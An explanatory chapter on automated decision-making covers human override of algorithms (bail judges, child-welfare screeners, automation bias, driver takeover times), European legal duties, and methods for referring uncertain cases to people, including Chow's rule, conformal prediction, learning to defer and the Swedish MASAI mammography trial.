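A more radical view is that some of these decisions should not be automated at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision on the prediction, such as COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It argues that such a system is illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids a set of recurring flaws.

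Several of these flaws correspond to the seven questions: the recorded outcome isn't the one that matters, the training cases differ from those in use, and people's lives are hard to predict. Other flaws would remain even if the predictions were good. An accurate forecast that a defendant will miss court does not show that jail is the right response, since a reminder or a bus ticket might work. People also need a way to contest a decision, and providing one removes much of the saving that made automation attractive. In the version published in 2024, Wang and colleagues argue that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms", meaning it does not deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers claim.

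It seems reasonable to make the developer prove that a model should be used, because the developer has the data and the people affected usually don't. Rejecting a model may lead to worse decisions if it simply returns them to unaided human judgement, which has many of the same flaws. Judges, for example, are inconsistent, and they never find out what a jailed defendant would have done either. But Wang and colleagues are right that there are often other options besides the model and unaided judgement.

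How heavy that burden should be depends on what the prediction leads to. Taken literally, the definition covers a sepsis alert, because the alert predicts an individual patient's future. But a false alarm mostly just takes up some of a nurse's time, and the hospital eventually learns who became ill. A fraud score falls outside the literal definition because it concerns what someone has already done, yet nearly all the objections apply more strongly to it.

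### Where the system ends

Every answer in the table depends on what the system includes. An anti-lock brake is an excellent feedback system when the system is only the wheel, brake and controller. When the system also includes the driver, nobody corrects a bad choice of speed in time, and anti-lock brakes made almost no difference to fatal crashes overall. A regulator that studies crash records and changes its rules adds another feedback loop, but that loop takes years.

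A wider boundary can also make a system look better. Epic's first sepsis model was weak, but it looked better in the MetroHealth trial, which included the staff who responded to it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, whose authors include all four critics of predictive optimization, argues that the boundary should also include the decision that a prediction supports and the outcome that follows.

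The 2021 flood in Germany's Ahr valley shows how much the wider boundary can matter, because the warning system as a whole failed even though the afternoon forecast was good enough to act on. On the afternoon of 14 July, forecasters predicted that the river would rise above 5 m, when the previous record from its gauge was about 3.7 m. They lowered the forecast in the early evening and then raised it again. The district ordered an evacuation only at about 11 p.m., and more than 130 people died in the valley.

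The boundary should therefore include the person harmed by an error, because correcting the model later comes too late to help them.

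## Human override

Many organizations that automate decisions let a person stop, reverse or replace them. Human override protects people only if the reviewer notices an error, has the time and authority to act on it, and is right more often than the system in the cases they override. An organization can grant authority in a job description, but it can't create the other conditions that way.

### The override condition

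Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share $e$ of them wrong. A reviewer reverses a share $d$ of the wrong decisions and a share $f$ of the right ones. If correcting an error saves a cost $c$ and spoiling a correct decision adds a cost $s$, overriding helps only when

$$d\,e\,c > f\,(1-e)\,s$$

A human reviewer can catch most of a system's errors and still increase the total. If the system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and the reviewer corrects 60 of those but also reverses one in ten of the 900 correct decisions, the number of errors rises from 100 to 130. When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overrides help only if more than half of them are right, and here only 60 of 150 are. If each error caught prevents ten times as much harm as a wrong override causes, the same reviewer does far more good than harm.

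Human review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more decisions than they spoil, which gets harder as the system improves. If a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of them corrects 6, and must wrongly override fewer than 6 of the 990 correct decisions to reduce the total number of errors. A reviewer who improved the results of a weak system may therefore worsen those of a more accurate successor.

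A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still be right to override it when they know a relevant fact that the system lacks. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should overrule it. The difficulty is telling facts that justify an override from details that only seem important.

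### Screeners with faulty scores

Some of the best field evidence for human override comes from a software fault. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that condenses hundreds of administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool marked the most worrying reports as mandatory investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong, partly because database queries had returned zeros instead of real entries.

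De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated 66% of all reports that the tool showed as mandatory, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low and around 30% of the others. The county then accepted for services more than half of the investigated reports in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Staff had apparently recognized need that the displayed scores missed.

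The staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, an inflated score made little difference to how they treated a report, and they still investigated most of the reports marked by mistake. The study can't show how many correct recommendations the staff overrode, because nobody investigated the reports they dropped.

People were also well placed to catch this kind of fault. Staff heard the call themselves and could look up the original records, which were still correct. They had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the extra information and the experience helped, but they couldn't test either explanation in past data, and they ask whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

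### Judges who overrule risk scores

Most bail judges in one large US city did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

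An override may mean only that a judge accepts more risk than the tool's designers did. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. To estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants, the researchers compared strict and lenient judges, as Rambachan did in New York.

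On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The one in ten who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar in its data, but they made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also released fewer people after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on bail.

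A randomized trial of another tool gave a different result. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares cases in which a judge received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used US risk tool, with cases in which the judge did not. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, and the overrides were not reliably correct. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports that the tool alone made more wrong decisions than the judges did, because it recommended cash bail too readily. Removing the judges' discretion would probably have reduced errors in the first court and increased them in the second.

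Overrides can also serve aims that a risk score leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges in Virginia departed from sentencing recommendations in systematic ways that suggested they had other objectives. A court may have good reason to be lenient with a young offender whose predicted risk is high. But judges can also use their discretion for bad reasons. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar White ones. The costs $c$ and $s$ have to cover such aims and injustices as well as missed court dates.

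### People and AI in experiments

Laboratory studies can measure how well a person, a system and the two together perform the same task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly concern override. They measured differences in Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

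On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

One group of researchers used the same experimental design for three tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. Adding human judgment made the results worse than the AI's own on one task and better on another. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI. In 1,000 reviews, the AI alone would make 270 errors and people using it would make 310, so they spoiled 40 more decisions than they corrected. On pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI, which would reduce the AI's 270 errors per 1,000 pictures to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues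 suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

The same team's update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two, by 0.35 in the 171 comparisons that allowed the test. AI agents carried out the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may change. The general pattern is more believable because it matches the earlier analysis.

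"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because an organization often doesn't know in advance which is better. When it knows the system is better, these results are a good reason not to have people review every case.

### Automation bias

Reviewers who defer to the system overturn fewer correct decisions but also miss its errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded.

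Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced group classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better when the suggestion was wrong, but still classified only 46% correctly, compared with 82% when it was right.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of attributing a score to an AI. More than 1,300 Greek teachers saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or another person. In an example described by Silicon Canals, the work was worth 8 points but the displayed score was 5, and the screen showed everything needed to spot the mistake. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks ended up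 22% further from a fair mark if the label said AI, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. For example, if teachers left a harsh human score one point too low on average, they would leave an AI's 1.22 points too low. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The effect is modest, but it disadvantages only students whose work was scored too low.

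Reviewers also differ in ability. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study that gave nearly 4,000 people a face-recognition test and compared their judgements of similarity with those of six facial-recognition systems. The systems agreed most with the people who scored highest. The study did not test whether anyone could catch a false match, but the wide spread in scores is a reason to test reviewers before relying on them. Strong recognizers may also share some of the systems' mistakes, because they may rate the same faces as similar.

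A high rate of agreement doesn't prove automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That would be reasonable if the tool were right 95% of the time and the police overrode it in the 5% of cases where it was wrong. An audit therefore needs to examine what the police do when the tool is wrong.

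People can also trust a system too little, especially after seeing it make mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where a right answer already exists. They add that too little trust appears mostly in forecasts of behaviour. Risk scores are forecasts of this kind, which may be why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too heavily on them.

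### Authority on paper

A reviewer may notice an error and still let it stand. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS paper reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. Under Robodebt, targets for the number of debt notices led many employees to process the notices without proper review.

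A recommendation can also change the consequences a decision has for the person making it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One plausible reason is that a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice has an excuse if things go wrong. Similarly, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before a contested election, with little change in misconduct.

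Reviewers also do not reliably correct unfairness. The EDPS paper describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

### Attention, skill and takeover time

Even a willing reviewer struggles to oversee a system that rarely fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers install a controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. People can't watch closely for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Their skills also fade without practice, yet taking over usually demands unusual skill.

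Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of a situation, and Esin Kiris tested in 1995 how well people take over when automation fails. Volunteers made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had mainly watched the system understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had stayed involved, although both groups had seen the same information. Endsley later called this an automation conundrum, because supervisors become less prepared to take over as a system becomes more reliable.

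Evidence on loss of skill is more mixed. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomized, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they are now less able to catch the AI's mistakes than when the hospital introduced it.

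Researchers have measured takeover time most thoroughly in cars. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels about 81 m in that time. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had practised a takeover before, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or looking at another task.

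The average takeover time is a poor basis for a safeguard, because slow drivers are the most likely to crash. When Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over without urgency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. That works far better for a planned motorway exit than for an obstacle 50 m ahead.

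Making drivers watch the road doesn't solve the problem. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of drivers let a partly automated car hit an object in front of it. Victor and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2018, reported that these drivers crashed with their eyes on the object and their hands on the wheel, because they had expected the car to avoid hitting it.

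### Legitimacy and blame

If override often fails, a rule that requires it may do harm by making a bad system seem acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies and concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight required of them, so the policies legitimize flawed algorithms without correcting them. Two US state supreme courts, for example, accepted risk scores in sentencing on the grounds that judges remain free to decide how much weight to give them.

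A later study supports the point about legitimacy. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, summarized by HKU Law (2026), people considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human judge's. The difference vanished when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, although among Black liberals it only shrank. The abstract calls the danger of such minimal review "human-washing".

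Green would require the agency to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that its form of oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. This is reasonable, since testing reviewers takes much less effort than dealing with a scandal. Override can still be useful in the meantime. The Allegheny staff corrected real errors, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that a decision-maker may need to overrule an algorithm when its data are wrong or a case is unusual. People may also have a moral claim to individual consideration, whether or not it makes decisions more accurate.

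The EDPS paper takes a middle position, treating human oversight as one safeguard among several. It also presents a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who assumes that reviewers will sometimes be mistaken or biased. Under his proposal, organizations would rotate reviewers, have several decide together and publish tests of how well the oversight works.

Ineffective override can also shift blame onto the human operator. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. But accident investigators also criticized Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, even though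 researchers had known for decades that people monitoring automation tend to lose attention.

Punishing an operator can't make it much easier to keep paying attention to an uneventful road, but the company can change the shifts, the monitoring and the car. As far as the driver's own conduct goes, it is fair to object that the driver neglected their only job, and that excusing operators would remove a reason to pay attention.

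### Duties under European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

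Under European regulators' guidance, a decision still counts as "solely" automated, and so falls under the article, when an employee approves every output without the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

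Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

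These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 requires that override be possible, but doesn't require anyone to measure whether overrides improve decisions.

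### Designing an override that works

An organization can measure $d$ and $f$ by planting errors among the decisions a reviewer checks. Airport scanners already insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and show screeners at once whether they caught the fake, which also helps keep them attentive. An office could do the same with old cases whose outcomes it knows. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors and reverses 20 of 200 correct decisions, then $d$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 0.1, the same as for the reviewer above who raised the number of errors from 100 to 130.

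Such a reviewer can still be useful if an override requires a second reviewer to agree. If the two have the same abilities and work independently, then in the same 1,000 cases they correct 36 errors and spoil 9 correct decisions, which leaves 73 errors instead of the system's 100. If either can override alone, they correct 84 errors but spoil 171 correct decisions. That rule makes sense only where the errors they catch are much more harmful than the ones they introduce, as when a false facial match could lead to an arrest. Both rules help less if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

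Reviewers need information that the system lacks or may have recorded wrongly, as the Allegheny staff had. Explanations are a less dependable aid. The EDPS paper describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which wrong treatment advice did more damage when it came with a simple explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found no clear effect of explanations in 2024 and a benefit in 2026. Where time allows, it is probably better to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, because this leaves evidence of when the output changed their minds.

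The organization should also ask for a specific reason for each override, such as a wrong entry or a decisive fact missing from the data, and check later how often each kind of reason was right. This would help it tell which reviewers find real exceptions and which ones imagine them. The organization shouldn't penalize reviewers for disagreeing with the system, or they will approve everything. Reviewers also need regular practice making decisions without the system, and training that includes examples of its failures.

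A human override should allow enough time for the slowest competent reviewer. If 5% of drivers need more than 15 seconds to take over and the car can give only 10 seconds' warning, the car has to be able to stop safely without them.

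## Referring uncertain cases to people

A model can abstain when its answer is likely to be wrong, and the case then goes to a person or a default. Researchers also call this selective prediction or a reject option. Abstention directs reviewers to likely errors, which they would have to find without help if they checked every decision. It works only if the model's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong, and if someone has time to decide the cases it refers.

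### When a referral is worth its cost

C. K. Chow, an early researcher in pattern recognition, worked out when a model should abstain. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a referral costs $d$. If the most likely answer has probability $p_{\max}$, giving that answer has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$. Referral is cheaper when $1 - p_{\max} > d$, which is the same as

$$p_{\max} < 1 - d$$

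With $d = 0.1$, the model answers if it is at least 90% sure and otherwise refers the case. On a yes-or-no question, it answers yes if the probability of yes is above 0.9 and no if it is below 0.1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter as long as it is on the right side of each threshold. If $d$ is more than 0.5, the model should never refer a yes-or-no question, since its best guess is right at least half the time.

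The referral cost $d$ must include the reviewer's own mistakes. If the reviewer's time adds 0.04 and the reviewer is wrong in 6% of cases, $d$ is 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. The version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the cost vary from case to case, for example when a specialist is harder to reach at night.

The range of cases worth referring shifts when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.1 and a referral has a loss of 0.05. If the probability of disease is $p$, clearing the patient has an expected loss of $p$, and raising an alarm has an expected loss of $0.1(1-p)$. Both exceed the referral's loss of 0.05 when $p$ is between 5% and 50%. The model should therefore refer a patient with a 6% chance of disease, even though that patient is 94% likely to be healthy.

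### How many cases to refer

Suppose a model answers 1,000 cases. It assigns its answer a 99% probability of being correct in 600 of them, 95% in 200, 80% in 100 and 60% in the last 100. If those probabilities are accurate, the expected number of errors is 76. The table shows what happens as the model refers more cases to people, starting with the least certain. The last column is the number of errors plus 0.1 for each referral.

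| Cases referred | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% | 76 |
| 100 | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 46 |
| 200 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 36 |
| 400 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 46 |

The first 100 referrals prevent 40 of the model's errors, the next 100 prevent 20, and the 200 after that prevent only 10. Chow proved in 1970 that this pattern is general. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to referrals equals the rejection threshold, so each further referral prevents less error than the one before.

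The table assumes that the model is right 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that such probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. If the model were right in only 85% of those 200 cases, it would make 30 errors instead of 10. Referring them all would prevent those 30 errors and be only as bad as making 20, but Chow's rule would still leave them to the model because its stated confidence is above 0.9. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong. If the true outcomes are on record, an operator can check the probabilities by grouping past answers by stated confidence and counting the errors in each group.

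### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee that holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of possible answers, called labels. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the model on some past cases and set aside $n$ others as a calibration set.
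2. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one of rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses the user will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th score.
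4. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and return all those that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, so that the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives a patient an 85% chance of pneumonia, the set contains only pneumonia. If it gives 48% to pneumonia and 41% to heart failure, the set contains both, and the hospital can refer the patient to a doctor. The guarantee is

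$$P(\text{the set contains the true label}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new case's true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks when sorted with the 99 calibration scores. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true label. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but with larger sets. Under distribution shift, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

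The 90% is also an average over everyone. If one group makes up nine-tenths of the cases, the sets could contain the true label for 95% of that group and 45% of everyone else, and the average would still be 90%. An operator can calibrate each group separately, but a group with fewer than nine calibration cases is too small for $\alpha = 0.1$, because the required rank is higher than the number of scores. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that no useful method can extend the guarantee to every individual without further assumptions.

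Average coverage of 90% also does not guarantee 90% accuracy in the cases the model decides alone. Suppose a hospital lets the model decide whenever the prediction set has one label, which happens in 600 of 1,000 cases, and refers the other 400 to people. Coverage of 90% allows 100 of the 1,000 sets to miss the true label. If all 100 misses fall among the 600 automated decisions, the model is right in only 83% of them. A hospital that wants 90% accuracy in those cases has to measure it separately.

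### Learning to defer

Chow's rule with a fixed $d$ treats the reviewer as equally good at every case. Learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed under that name in *Predict Responsibly* (2018), also models where the person is likely to err. If $c$ is the cost of the person's time, the system should refer case $x$ when

$$P(\text{person is right} \mid x) - c > p_{\max}(x)$$

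Suppose the model assigns its answer a 70% probability of being right on each of two scans, and $c$ is 0.05. The radiologist is right about 95% of scans like the first and 65% of scans like the second. The system refers the first scan, because $0.95 - c = 0.90$ is more than 0.70, and decides the second itself, because $0.65 - c = 0.60$ is less. Chow's rule with $d = 0.1$ would refer both, and referring the second would probably make the result worse.

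In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a related method on past mammograms from the UK, where two radiologists read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. They reported that it reduced false positives by 25%, with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Radiologists did not use the system on current patients in the test.

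The method needs records of the reviewers' own decisions on cases whose true outcomes later became known. Courts and welfare offices often lack those outcomes. The records also go out of date when experienced staff leave or the remaining staff improve at one kind of case.

### Confidence far from the data

The main objection to abstention is that a model can be very confident about a case unlike any it has learned from. Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It learned from applicants earning between 10,000 and 50,000 a year, and its log-odds of repayment (the logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of default) are

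$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.1\,(\text{income in thousands} - 30)$$

For someone earning 50,000, the formula gives an 88% chance of repayment, so with $d = 0.1$ the lender refers the application. For an income of 130,000 it gives 99.995%, and the lender approves the loan automatically. The formula gives its highest probabilities to incomes like this one, even though the data used to fit it included no such applicants. The income may also be a typing error for 13,000, which would give 15%.

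Neural networks can behave the same way. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that in a common type of network, confidence almost always approaches 100% as an input moves farther and farther from the training data.

Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that low confidence, the usual trigger for referral, fails where a model has no examples to learn from. Near the decision boundary, the line where a model switches from one answer to another, cases of both kinds typically overlap, so low confidence is reasonable if there are plenty of examples. Without examples, the boundary's position depends on the form of the model, and distance from it means very little. They therefore recommend always sending rare combinations of facts to a person. In IBM's resignation project, people inspected such cases manually, including that of the employee in Australia who had gone a long time without promotion.

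### Detecting unfamiliar cases

One safeguard is to test separately whether a case resembles the training data, and to refer it to a person if it doesn't, however confident the model is. This test, called out-of-distribution detection, works well when the difference is large. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared detectors on photographs, and the better ones had an AUC of roughly 0.95 for images very different from the training data, but just under 0.8 for images that looked similar to it.

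More recent evidence suggests that this gap is hard to close. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that rely on the classifier's own confidence or internal features. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns the features that separate them, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane that has one of those features, yet assign low confidence to a blurred image of an ordinary dog. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

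Their criticism applies less directly to a separate model of what normal inputs look like, but such models have failed too. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained several of these models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the training photographs.

A detection method that works in one field also may not work in another. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) compared 24 detection methods on 14 sets of medical images and found that results from everyday photographs did not carry over.

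Even a fairly good detector can create a lot of work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It refers 80 unfamiliar cases and misses 20, but it also refers 990 ordinary ones. That much extra review may be acceptable for cancer scans, though probably not for small loans. Simple checks take less work and should come first. A rule that refers any income outside the training range would catch the typing error above.

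No detector of unfamiliar inputs can find a case whose recorded facts look normal but now mean something different. For example, an IBM employee's record may look the same after a retention contract expires. An operator finds the resulting errors by checking outcomes.

### Breast screening in Sweden

A randomized trial in Sweden shows how a form of referral works with patients. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, called MASAI, which assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

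The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists had instructions to display the marks only at the end of their own reading. The software failed to analyse 342 scans, which went to ordinary double reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The table combines results from the two papers.

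| | With AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met that aim. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the ratio as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an 18% increase.

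Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed (82 against 93), so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found within two years otherwise. Finding them early may save lives later, but some might never have caused illness. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive type of pre-invasive cancer, which is reassuring. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

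Unlike in pure abstention, a radiologist read every scan in the trial, and the software determined only which scans got a second reading. It also sorted scans by risk instead of uncertainty. The two criteria are similar here, because missing a cancer is so much worse than a false alarm that even a small chance of cancer justifies a referral. Radiologists rejected many of the software's warnings. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, about 1% of the total, despite instructions to recall them unless the finding was obviously false.

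The extra cancers were probably found more because of the marks and scores than because of the referrals, since removing a second reading does not by itself find cancers. The trial cannot separate these effects. It also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Results vary between studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that another Swedish study found about 4% more cancers when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study found 14% more when AI supported a single reader.

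A referral system can also miss the cases that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of the same software on Norwegian scans. The version used in the Swedish trial gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, but only 45.0% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Under the Swedish rule, the other 55% would have had a single reading. The newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%. An update can change which scans get a second reading without helping much with the cancers radiologists overlook.

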